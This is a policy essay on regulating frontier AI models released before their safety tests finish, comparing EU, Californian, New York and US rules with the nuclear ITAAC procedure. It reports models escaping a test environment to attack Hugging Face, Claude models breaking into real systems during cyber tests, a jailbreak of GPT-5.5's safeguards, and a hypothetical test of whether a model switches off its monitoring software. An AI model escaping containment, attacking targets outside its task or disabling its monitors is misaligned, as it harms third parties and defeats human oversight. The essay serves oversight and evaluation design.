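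Suppose a developer releases a model on Monday 1 March 2027. If it has finished its biological tests but is still writing them up, it may send the interim report at once and the full one by Monday 22 March. If it is still running the tests at release, Measure 7.7 does not help, because it extends only the deadline for the report, not the one for the assessment. The extension would be too short for much testing anyway, since the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

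Read literally, the code also requires signatories to finish writing the report before release. They commit to creating it by then, and Measure 7.7 lets them delay only "providing" it. But an interim report would have little purpose if the full one already existed, so the drafters probably meant to allow some unfinished writing.

The interim report must give the developer's reasons for going ahead (Measure 7.2). These include a detailed justification for calling the risks acceptable, the safety margins the developer used, the conditions under which the justification would fail, and how the developer made the decision, including any part outside evaluators played. The report must also cover changes to the wider risk landscape (Measure 7.5), such as a new training method that other developers could copy, or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

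Until the full report arrives, the AI Office may therefore have the developer's conclusions without the evidence for them. Under Measures 7.3 and 7.4, the full report adds:

- every evaluation result that matters for understanding the risks, with an account of how the testers ran and scored each test and drew out the model's abilities
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
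- the access and resources that in-house and outside testers had
- the safeguards, with their known limitations
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or the reasons for not using one

Without these, a late report is hard to tell from a missing test, because a developer could write an equally confident justification in its interim report either way. But the AI Office does not have to wait three weeks to find out. The code requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results, which the office can ask to see. The Commission can also demand the documents that developers draw up under Article 55, and its request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers (European Commission's *Article 91*). A developer that has finished testing should be able to hand over raw results within a day or two. If it can't, the office has good reason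 to suspect that a test is missing.

The code does not define good faith or lay down a procedure for judging it, so the AI Office could reasonably tell developers in advance that it will accept a late full report only if they supply a list of finished tests with their interim report. If the office refuses the extension, the developer owes the full report on release day, but the refusal doesn't stop the release.

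### Permitted ways to test less

The code lets a developer do without outside evaluators in two situations.

In one, the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model might qualify for biological risks but not for cyberattacks. The developer must first identify the risks and find no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. It then runs lightweight benchmarks, both general and specific to the risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain that does not materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference in the models' abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk much.

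This is a sensible way to avoid retesting a slightly smaller version of last year's model, but it has weak points. A reference model must normally have been through the full assessment itself, but a model that was on the market before the code was published is exempt if the developer understands it well enough and has no other reason to think it unsafe. Lightweight benchmarks may also miss a dangerous skill that takes hours of work with tools to bring out. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or do the testing it skipped. The newer model can stay on the market during that time unless its own risks prove unacceptable.

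A recent model cannot serve as a reference until the AI Office has received its Model Report. A developer therefore should not be able to release one model on an interim report and immediately use that model to justify lighter testing of the next.

The other situation in which a developer may release a model without outside evaluation is when it looked early for qualified evaluators but could not appoint any. The code's example of an early search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. Evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models, and procedures for keeping information secure, and in some fields few people have all three.

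The developer then has to take the "additional uncertainty" into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code has no formula for this, and a developer could satisfy the wording with a single sentence. A regulator should ask what the developer changed because of the uncertainty. If it would have released the same model with the same safeguards to the same customers after an outside team had confirmed its results, it has not taken the uncertainty into account. The full explanation of why no outside team took part falls under Measure 7.4, so it too can arrive three weeks after release.

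### Allowing for what is unknown

Signatories have to define measurable risk tiers, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and at least one tier has to lie above the current model. When they compare the model with these tiers, they have to leave a safety margin. Under the code, the margin should allow for the possibility that the model will improve after the assessment, that testers failed to bring out its full abilities, that similar assessments were wrong in the past, and that users will get round the safeguards.

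Suppose a developer's next tier begins when a model can complete 60% of a set of laboratory planning tasks, and its new model completes 54%. If earlier models usually gained eight points when testers came back with better tools, the developer should treat the new model as having reached the tier, because the same gain would take it to 62%. Unfinished testing also calls for a wider margin, because the developer knows less about how far the result might move.

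The developer chooses the tiers and the margin but has to justify them. At Byron, the NRC's staff had helped design the programme, and everyone could see later whether the inspectors had reached its pass marks. Under the code, a developer that sets a generous tier can easily pass its own test, so the AI Office has to judge the tier as well as the score.

The code's recitals also recognise the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment of a risk. This gives a regulator some support for treating missing evidence as a reason for caution. But the recital's only conclusion from the principle is that developers should account for the expected growth in models' use and abilities when they identify risks. It does not forbid release while data are incomplete. Measure 4.2 offers stronger support because it requires a positive finding that the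 risks are acceptable, which a developer cannot make merely by having seen no evidence of danger.

### What the Commission can do about a gap

In August, the Commission gained fairly clear powers to demand documents, test models and fine developers. It also gained a power to hold back a model with unfinished tests, but that power is less clear because of how legislators drafted Article 93.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, which gives the official text as of July 2026, the Commission may request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". It may ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. This does not include Article 55, which sets out testing duties. The Commission may ask for measures to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation of the model has raised a serious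 and substantiated concern. It may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, with no further condition.

The Commission cannot use the clause on compliance to make a developer finish a biological or cyber evaluation. It would have to test the model itself and find a serious problem, or argue that restricting the model is necessary and appropriate while the evidence is missing. That argument seems reasonable for a severe, untested risk. But nobody has tried it yet, and a developer would surely reply that the Act does not require approval before release.

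Lawyers disagree about how strong this power is. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who sits on Ireland's AI Advisory Council, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and can at most impose fines. That is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 93, and Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a request made under Article 93. Scannell is right in practice, though, because the Commission can only restrict a model through its developer.

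If a developer in talks with the AI Office offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also make them legally binding and close the matter. For a regulator, binding commitments would be better than an informal promise to finish testing soon.

The office may not have the staff to do this often. Before August it depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. By May, OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to Mythos (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). In June, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the safety unit alone. People who know of missing tests can at least report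 them to the office through a confidential whistleblower channel (the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first real use of these powers concerned models still being tested. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three break-ins of its own. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

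In late August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the Act (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Many were about copyright and training data. In a separate set of requests, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). If the answers are inadequate, the office can then evaluate a model itself.

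In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many break-ins there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments since. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. By early December, it had still not opened the formal proceedings it was planning.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has publicly taken a stricter position than the Act. Таралеж's *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки*, a Bulgarian report, quotes her as saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She also warned that competition could push products into use before developers had tested them enough. Under the Act, a developer's warning does not prove that the risk is unacceptable, so the Commission would need more than that to block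 a release.

### Whether the Act reaches models under test

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how the Act treats a model that gets out of a closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

The Commission has given more than one answer on whether its rules cover internal testing. In September it told MLex that internal use of a model, including testing like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would look at each incident separately. In October a Commission official said that it would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). People familiar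 with the planned proceedings also told Bloomberg that the break-ins could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that case-by-case judgments did not provide enough legal certainty, and thinks the Act needs changing if the exemption covers escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, argued that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

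The October position is easy to defend but does little about unfinished testing. If the rules begin to apply only when a model escapes, they cannot require the developer to have tested it beforehand, and by the time the developer learns it needed an assessment, it is too late to do one.

The Commission's guidelines offer a better basis, because they count a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A company whose unreleased model writes and checks the code of its public chatbot might well meet that description. The full assessment would then be due before this internal use began, possibly months before the public release. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

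The Act's text gives the Commission some support, because two of its rules suggest that legislators expected some safety work before release. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its release. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the computing threshold, and if it seeks an exemption and loses, the duties apply from the moment the model passed the threshold. Companies will answer that the duties belong to providers, and that a firm becomes a model's provider by placing the model on the market. Until a court decides, a regulator looking at internal use can rely more safely on the code, because its signatories have promised to assess the risks of developing and using their models as well as of selling them.

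### American law requires disclosure

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk. The law defines this roughly as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

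Such a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Unlike the EU's Model Report, it cannot follow three weeks later. But California does not prescribe any particular assessment, so a developer only has to do the testing it promised in its own framework. A company that promised little can release a model with little testing as long as it describes this honestly, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

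SB 53 also deals with internal use more directly than the AI Act does. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months by default. The law doesn't require an official to approve a release, but the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

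New York's RAISE Act does not set a minimum for testing either. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish a framework and a transparency report, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

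The original ban would have let a regulator argue that releasing a powerful model without a key test was itself unreasonable. Under the amended law, the regulator has to show that the developer broke its own framework or misdescribed what it did.

Neither of the federal government's two actions in June 2026 required anyone to finish a test. Voluntary sharing under Executive Order 14409 concerns only the government's access to a model, so a developer could meet all of the order's terms for taking part before finishing its own evaluations.

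The Commerce Department's export order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from the market. Bertuzzi attributes the restriction to concern about cyber capabilities. For regulators, the case is a warning about what happens without a proper procedure for unfinished testing. The government could cut off access overnight, but finishing more tests would not automatically get the order lifted.

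### Disputes over late and missing reports

AI companies and their critics argued publicly several times about late safety reports in 2025, before California's law took effect or EU enforcement began. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. It told critics that the release was experimental, that it had already done safety testing and red-teaming, and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a commitment it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

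Calling a model "experimental" would probably not give a developer more time under the EU code now, because the deadline depends on when people in the EU first get the model.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, explaining that the model was not at the frontier of AI capability. This reasoning resembles the EU's exception for models that are similarly safe or safer. But a signatory using the exception must justify the comparison to the AI Office with benchmark scores, which OpenAI did not have to do in 2025.

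xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a report in August. Until then, outsiders had only Hendrycks's word that the company had run the tests and was just late in reporting them. Under the EU code, the AI Office could be in much the same position unless it asked for the results.

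In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work independently over long periods, which its indirect tests suggested this model could not do. Vague wording favours the company when the law enforces the company's own framework, so a regulator should settle what the framework requires before the release date, while the developer still has a reason to be clear.

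### The requirements side by side

| Regime | What must be complete before release | What may follow | Who can stop release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (binding) | No fixed list or date; the developer has to evaluate the model and assess its risks | Incident reports and continuing risk assessment | No prior approval; the Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, and fine a developer that refuses |
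| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The full risk assessment, with its evaluations, and a finding that the risks are acceptable | The Model Report, up to 15 business days later, if the AI Office accepts the developer's good faith and has an interim report | The developer, under its own commitment; the Commission only through the Act |
| California, SB 53 | A published framework and a transparency report; no minimum of testing beyond the framework | Regular summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Nobody under this law; the attorney general can seek penalties |
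| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same as California | Incident reports within 72 hours | Nobody under this law; the state can seek penalties |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Nothing; developers may share a model up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | Any testing the developer agrees to | Nobody |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | No safety testing | Not applicable | The Commerce Department, by restricting who may have access |

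## Demand a dated account of the unfinished work

A regulator has to know which tests are unfinished before it can decide what to do about them. A developer's assurance that testing is "nearly done" gives it nothing to check. American nuclear law requires reactor builders to account for each unfinished test by a fixed date, in enough detail for outsiders to object. Most of that procedure would work for AI.

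### From licence to fuel

At Byron, the utility had already built most of the plant when the parties argued about how to check it. Under rules that date from 1989, newer American reactors can have a combined licence, which lets a company build a reactor and then run it if the reactor passes a list of checks in the licence. The NRC calls these checks inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria, or ITAAC. Each item gives a design feature, the work needed to check it and the result that counts as passing. At Vogtle, a plant in Georgia with two new reactors, the items included pump flow rates, a 24-hour battery test, background noise in the control room and bullet-resistant doors. By law, the list has to be "necessary and sufficient" for reasonable assurance that the plant will comply with its licence and the NRC's rules.

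Section 52.99 of Title 10, which eCFR's *Inspection during construction; ITAAC schedules and notifications; NRC notices* reproduces as it stood in July 2026, sets out what the company must report. Section 52.103, available from FindLaw, governs the start of operation. Together they work like this:

1. The company sends the NRC a schedule for the checks within a year of getting the licence, or when construction starts if that is later. It updates the schedule every six months, and every 30 days in the last year before it plans to load fuel.
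2. Each time the company finishes an item, it sends a closure notice with enough information to demonstrate that it did the work and that the result meets the criterion.
3. If new information undermines a closed item, the company has to tell the NRC and demonstrate that the item still passes.
4. By 225 days before the planned fuel loading, the company sends a notice for every item still open. It has to describe the specific procedures and analytical methods it will use, and demonstrate that it will do the work and meet the criterion.
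5. When no items are left open, the company notifies the NRC that all of them are complete.
6. The NRC decides whether the plant meets every criterion. Until it finds that the plant does, the company may not operate the reactor or even load fuel.

A company must explain in its closure notice why it considers the work successful. According to the NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3*, the staff wanted an explanation that a technically informed reader could follow, and they sent back notices that lacked one. They read every notice, but only to judge whether the explanation supported the company's conclusion. Inspectors separately checked a sample of the work.

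The third and fifth steps date from the NRC's *Requirements for Maintenance of Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria* (2012). Builders finish some items years before they load fuel, and the earlier rules did not require them to report later problems with those items. Under NRC-approved industry guidance, they should now report such a problem within seven days of discovering it, or within 24 hours once they have declared everything complete.

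### A plan does not count as a pass

Under section 52.99(b), a company may go on designing, buying and building "at its own risk" before the NRC has accepted any item. If an item then fails, the company has to fix the fault or ask the NRC to amend the licence, no matter how much it has already spent on the building.

The notices for unfinished items do not relax the requirements either. They played no formal part in the NRC's final decisions on Vogtle, because the company still had to send a closure notice for each item once it had done the work. The NRC also recorded the two stages separately. Its *ITAAC Review Status Report* (2023) has two entries for the fuel-handling equipment at Vogtle's Unit 4. The staff marked the company's plan "Sufficient Information", and they marked the item as verified and completed only after the closure notice.

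The 225-day notices mainly serve the public. At least 180 days before the planned fuel loading, the NRC has to announce that the company intends to operate the reactor. Anyone whose interests this may affect then has 60 days to request a hearing on whether the plant meets or will meet the criteria. Objectors have to file before the remaining tests are done, so they need to see how the company will carry them out. The NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 4; Hearing Opportunity* (2022) directs them to look for inadequacies in the procedures and methods for those tests.

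An objector has to make a plausible initial case that the plant has missed or will miss a criterion, and that this would leave the public without adequate protection, which is hard to show when the test hasn't been run. If a company's notice leaves out required information, the objector can instead make a "claim of incompleteness", but must identify what is missing and explain why they can't make their case without it. Nuclear Watch South, a local group, complained of missing information at Vogtle in April 2020. TMIA's *Environmentalists Petition to Block Vogtle 3 Nuclear Fuel Load* reports that the group called the company's submissions "grossly incomplete" and had the support of an engineer who had worked on the checks.

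If a hearing concludes that the plant will meet a disputed criterion, the NRC must still find before fuel loading that the plant does meet it.

Section 52.103(c) allows "interim operation" of a reactor when the plant is ready but hearings are unfinished. It does not cover unfinished tests. According to the NRC's *Pre-Operational ITAAC Hearing Process for New Reactors*, the staff must find that the reactor meets all the criteria, and the commissioners must find reasonable assurance of safety for the interim period. The wording of the rule is less clear. In 2011 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, asked the NRC to clarify how interim operation fitted with the ban on operating before the final finding, but the NRC declined to do so in the rule it issued in 2012. A year later the commissioners delegated the final finding to their staff, who can therefore decide that the plant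 has passed while the commissioners are still considering an objection.

An AI regulator should likewise distinguish disputed test results from tests that have not taken place. If a model's cyber tests are finished but an outside expert disputes the scoring, the regulator has evidence to weigh and might reasonably allow limited use while it does so. It can't allow limited use on that basis when there are no results to weigh.

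The NRC has since carried these rules into Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules. Section 53.1452 (eCFR, *Operation under a combined license*) repeats section 52.103 almost word for word, including the 60 days for objections, the provision for interim operation and the ban on operating before the final finding.

### How Vogtle used the notices

Southern Nuclear, the company building Vogtle's Units 3 and 4, received both licences on 10 February 2012. It began filing notices of unfinished items long before it had to. Its *Notice of Uncompleted ITAAC 225-days Prior to Initial Fuel Load* (2016), which covers a single item at Unit 3, came more than four years before the fuel-loading date the company later announced.

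That date was 23 November 2020. *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3; Hearing Opportunity* (Federal Register, 2020) records that, by the time the NRC invited objections, the company had filed notices for every item still open 315 days before it, 90 days earlier than the rule required. The company also asked the NRC's staff to review the notices, which the staff were not obliged to do. The review brought out disagreements about what a criterion meant, or how much an item covered, while there was still time to settle them.

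*Status of Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria Closure* (Nieh, 2020), a memorandum to the commissioners, gives the clearest account of the unfinished work. On 31 August 2020, twelve weeks before the planned date, Unit 3 had 399 items. The staff had verified 142 and were reviewing three more. They had no closure notice for the other 254, but they had read the company's plan for each one and judged the methods acceptable. They had also completed about 85% of their planned inspection work. Unit 3 was therefore 36% complete by items verified and about 85% complete by inspection work, but an outsider could not have learned from either figure which systems remained untested.

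*Notice of Uncompleted ITAAC 225-days Prior to Initial Fuel Load* (Yox, 2022) lists 279 items that Southern Nuclear had not finished for Unit 4 and refers to a plan for each. Michael Yox, the company's regulatory affairs director, included items that were only partly done. The company sometimes sent a notice for the finished part of an item. In one, about coatings at Unit 3, Yox reported an analysis of one group of coatings and named the remaining parts: other coatings, tags and signs, ventilation filters, and fire barriers. The NRC continued to count such items as unfinished.

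Yox also reserved the right to replace Unit 4's planned methods with ones the company had used at Unit 3 and stated that the letter contained no new regulatory commitments. A regulator that wants a plan to bind the company would have to make it a condition.

| | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the original licence | 875 | 869 |
| Items in the licence at the end | 398 | 364 |
| Planned fuel loading | 23 November 2020 | 2 September 2022 |
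| Items still open | 254 without a closure notice, 12 weeks before the planned date | 279, 33 weeks before the planned date |
| Company reports all items complete | 29 July 2022 | 20 July 2023 |
| NRC finds that the plant meets all the criteria | 3 August 2022 | 28 July 2023 |

The NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 4* gives the starting and ending counts for Unit 4. The totals fell because the NRC approved licence amendments that changed the lists, partly by merging items and removing duplicates.

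Both reactors were late. The NRC issued its finding for Unit 3 more than 20 months after the company had planned to load fuel, and for Unit 4 almost 11 months after. The notices were evidently more useful for settling methods than for predicting dates. But once the company had finished, the NRC needed only five days for Unit 3 and eight for Unit 4, rather than the 17 it had allowed itself. It could move that fast because its staff had been reading plans and closing items for years.

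### The same account for an AI model

No AI law requires a notice like this. A regulator could still ask for one, and in Europe it would go well with the interim report that signatories of the code send when their full report is late. The developer should fill in one entry for each group of tests and give:

- the risk, and the part of its safety claim that depends on the tests
- the acceptance criterion, and the date on which it fixed that criterion
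- the exact version of the model, with the tools, instructions and safeguards it had during the tests
- how many tests it planned, how many it has run, how many of those are valid, and how many it has analysed
- any tests it has dropped or changed since the first plan, with the reason
- for unfinished work, the method it will use, the person responsible and the completion date

The developer should also confirm that its list is complete. An NRC presentation, *Uncompleted ITAAC Notifications (UINs) And Scheduled Fuel Load Notifications* (Bloom, 2013), included wording for companies to state either that they had sent all their notices or that more would follow. Without such a statement, a regulator can't tell whether the developer finished an unlisted test or forgot to list it.

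The nuclear timetable needs more adjustment. The NRC assumes that a reactor takes four or five years to build, so 225 days is roughly an eighth to a sixth of that time. The same share of a 20-day testing programme would be about three days, which is too short for anyone to read a test plan and get a bad one changed. The regulator should instead base the deadline on how long it needs to read the plan and reply. A deadline ten working days before release might be enough, with updates every few days at first and daily in the final week. The 24-hour limit for reporting a problem with a finished test could stay.

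### Model M on day 12

Suppose a developer has planned 20 days of testing for a new model, Model M, and on day 12 it tells the regulator that it would like to release early. Its form contains these figures:

| Risk | Planned | Run | Valid | Still to do | Promised for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 600 | 600 | 600 | Nothing | Finished on day 9 |
| Cyber offence | 600 | 300 | 300 | 300 tests | Day 17 |
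| Loss of control | 400 | 250 | 0 | Repair the set-up, rerun 250 tests, run the other 150 | Day 20 |
| Manipulation | 200 | 0 | 0 | All 200 tests | Day 20 |
| Total | 1,800 | 1,150 | 900 | 900 valid results | Day 20 |

The developer has run 1,150 of 1,800 tests (64%) in 60% of the time, so it is slightly ahead of schedule by number of tests run. But only 900 tests (50%) have produced valid results, all in two areas. The regulator has no usable results for loss of control or manipulation.

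The total would mislead even later in the programme. If the developer finished everything except the manipulation tests, it would have 1,600 valid results, or 89%, and still know nothing about that risk. It could also raise the share of tests run from 64% to 72% today just by dropping the manipulation tests from its plan. The lists at Vogtle shrank by more than half, but the NRC had to approve the changes. An AI developer can usually change its plan without approval, so the form has to include the tests it has dropped.

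The invalid tests also delay the completion date. The developer still needs 900 valid results. At its pace so far of about 96 tests a day, it won't finish until day 22, even if it repairs the fault immediately and the remaining tests take no longer than the earlier ones. If it counted the 250 invalid tests as done, it would have 650 left and would expect to finish on day 19. The regulator should ask how the developer will work about 17% faster, as it must to keep its promise of day 20.

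The loss-of-control tests need the fullest explanation. Suppose they put Model M in a simulated office network and record whether it tries to switch off the software that monitors it. On day 11, an engineer notices that nobody had connected the off switch. The model got a perfect score on all 250 runs because it could not have failed. A good entry would explain the fault and the repair, and describe a check that the repair worked, such as a script that flips the switch to confirm that the test records it. It would also list any other tests that used the same network. If the cyber tests did, their 300 results are in doubt too, and the valid share of the programme drops to a third.

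The regulator would have learned none of this from the accurate statement that loss-of-control testing was more than 60% complete.

Model M's biological testing is finished, but the model may not have passed. A nuclear company can close an item only when the result meets the criterion, whereas an AI developer may finish all its tests and find that the model is too capable. The developer's closure notice should therefore give the result next to the criterion it set beforehand.

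### Disputed criteria

The most obvious objection to copying the nuclear procedure is that reactor criteria are settled in advance. Engineers know what flow a cooling pump has to deliver, and the NRC writes the figure into the licence. There is no agreed limit on how good a model may be at cyberattacks, and experts disagree about whether the usual tests measure the right thing.

The nuclear criteria are less settled than the objection implies. By the time Southern Nuclear finished Unit 3, the licence had reached amendment 188, and some of those amendments had changed the criteria. The procedure guarantees that everyone knows which criterion applies on a given day and who approved any change. AI developers can offer much the same assurance without agreeing on what is safe. Model M's developer might write down on day 1 that it will treat success on 20% of the cyber tests as dangerous. The regulator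 may think that limit far too lenient, but if the model scores 24% on day 20, the developer cannot claim that the limit was always 30%.

By law, meeting all of a reactor's criteria is enough to give the NRC reasonable assurance that the company built the plant properly. (The company must still meet other licence conditions before loading fuel, as Veil (2022) reminded the commissioners in *Finding in Accordance With 10 CFR 52.103(g)*.) Nobody can yet write a list of AI tests that would give a regulator the same assurance. A completed form would establish that the developer did what it planned, but the regulator would still have to judge whether the plan was good enough.

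### A model that changes during testing

The other common objection is that developers keep training and adjusting a model during the tests, unlike a reactor, which stays the same while inspectors examine it. A test result from one version of the model may therefore not hold for a later one.

Reactors change during testing too. After Southern Nuclear closed two items at Unit 3, it changed the design of the turbine building to make every level three feet higher, and it had to give notice demonstrating that both items still passed. It eventually sent such notices for three items at Unit 3 and four at Unit 4. The NRC's *Guidance for ITAAC Closure Under 10 CFR Part 52* (2015) sets thresholds for when a company has to do this, including a design change that affects the result, new parts that need checking, and a repair that the company will verify by a significantly different method. For a model,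 the equivalents might be further training, access to a new tool, and a different test set-up.

It is much harder, though, to tell what else a change to a model affects. Raising a floor in the turbine building has no effect on the control room's batteries. Further training adjusts numbers throughout the model, and training meant to make it better at programming could also make it better at deceiving people. The NRC treats a closed item as closed until someone has reason to reopen it. After further training, an AI regulator should instead treat every finished test as open until the developer shows, by argument or by repeating a sample of the tests, that the old result still holds. Smaller changes, such as a stricter filter on the model's answers, might reopen only the tests that depend on them.

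For this to work, the developer has to record which version it tested. It can do so with a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files change. The regulator can then compare each entry's fingerprint with that of the version the developer wants to release.

### Who bears the risk

The evidence for the nuclear procedure is limited. Unit 3 was the first reactor to complete it, according to the NRC's 2022 announcement, and Unit 4 has the same design and owner. The two cases show that a company can account for hundreds of unfinished tests and that a regulator can keep up, but nobody knows whether the plant is safer as a result. The procedure also took a lot of staff. For Unit 3, the NRC had six people working only on closure notices and about two dozen more in reserve. The EU's AI Office has a few dozen people for AI safety across all developers,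 so it would have to keep the form short and concentrate on the most serious risks.

Permission to proceed at one's own risk is the part of the NRC's approach that fits AI least well. A company that keeps building a reactor before the NRC has accepted its tests risks its own money, because a reactor without fuel cannot cause a nuclear accident. But other people's safety may be at risk when a developer keeps using an untested model, even internally. For example, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, before any release.

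The NRC counts its 225 days back from fuel loading because that is when a reactor first becomes dangerous. A model may become dangerous when it first gets access to real tools or starts work on the company's own systems, which can be months before release. If a regulator has the power to ask at that stage, it should require the developer's first account of unfinished tests before internal use begins and a new one before release.

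## Judge the test plan and the testers before the results are in

A developer can describe its unfinished tests honestly and still have a poor testing programme. So the regulator also has to judge whether the tests are worth finishing and whether the people running them can do the job, and it can start judging both on the first day.

Appendix 3 of the EU code of practice, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires evaluations in the full risk assessment to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result is accurate in the test's own setting. This takes enough runs, no test questions in the training data, and people who read what the model did. A test has external validity if its result is a fair guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. It is reproducible if another team with the same data, code and conditions gets consistent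 results.

Model M's loss-of-control test had no internal validity because its off switch was disconnected. Even with the switch connected, the test could lack external validity if the simulated office had three computers and no staff.

### Which version, with which safeguards

Under the code, a "model" usually means several versions together. The assessment must cover the most advanced version, that same version with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. Tests without safeguards measure what the model could do for someone who bypassed them, and tests with safeguards measure how hard they are to bypass. The more a developer relies on a safeguard to call a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly its testers must try to defeat that safeguard.

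A developer can change the model while others are testing it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, received an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. It learned on 11 November that the second version was final. On 12 November, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. Apart from results it labelled as coming from an early version, METR reported only what it had collected after the warning. Because METR published these dates, readers can see which results count and how little time it had to get them. A regulator should ask every tester for a similar list of dates.

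Safeguards can change even later than the model, since many of them are separate software. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed six hours of expert red-teaming to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method for bypassing the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and its own external red-teaming had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. A regulator in that position knows that the old safeguards failed and has only the developer's word about the new ones, so it should record AISI's test of the final safeguards as not run.

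### A test for every risk

The regulator can compare the developer's lists of risks and tests to find gaps. It should also check what an outside report covers before counting it as a test. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max dealt with the risks of AI greatly speeding up AI research and of AI escaping and sustaining itself. METR stated that it had not assessed misuse, weapons, persuasion or alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend). A developer could truthfully write that independent experts had evaluated such a model even if no outsider had tested whether it could help make a biological weapon.

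Comparing the lists will not reveal a risk that nobody thought of. After Claude models broke into real systems during cyber tests in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a cyber exercise that looked partly simulated and partly real and that could not be solved by attacking only the permitted targets.

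One way to find such gaps is to ask which recent incidents, at any company, the plan would have caught. OpenAI built a test of this kind after its models attacked Hugging Face. It gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a tempting target outside the assignment. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the model, the older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that this was limited evidence about other tasks, because the test used only two planted targets in unusually difficult exercises.

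### Pass marks, counting rules and the response to a failure

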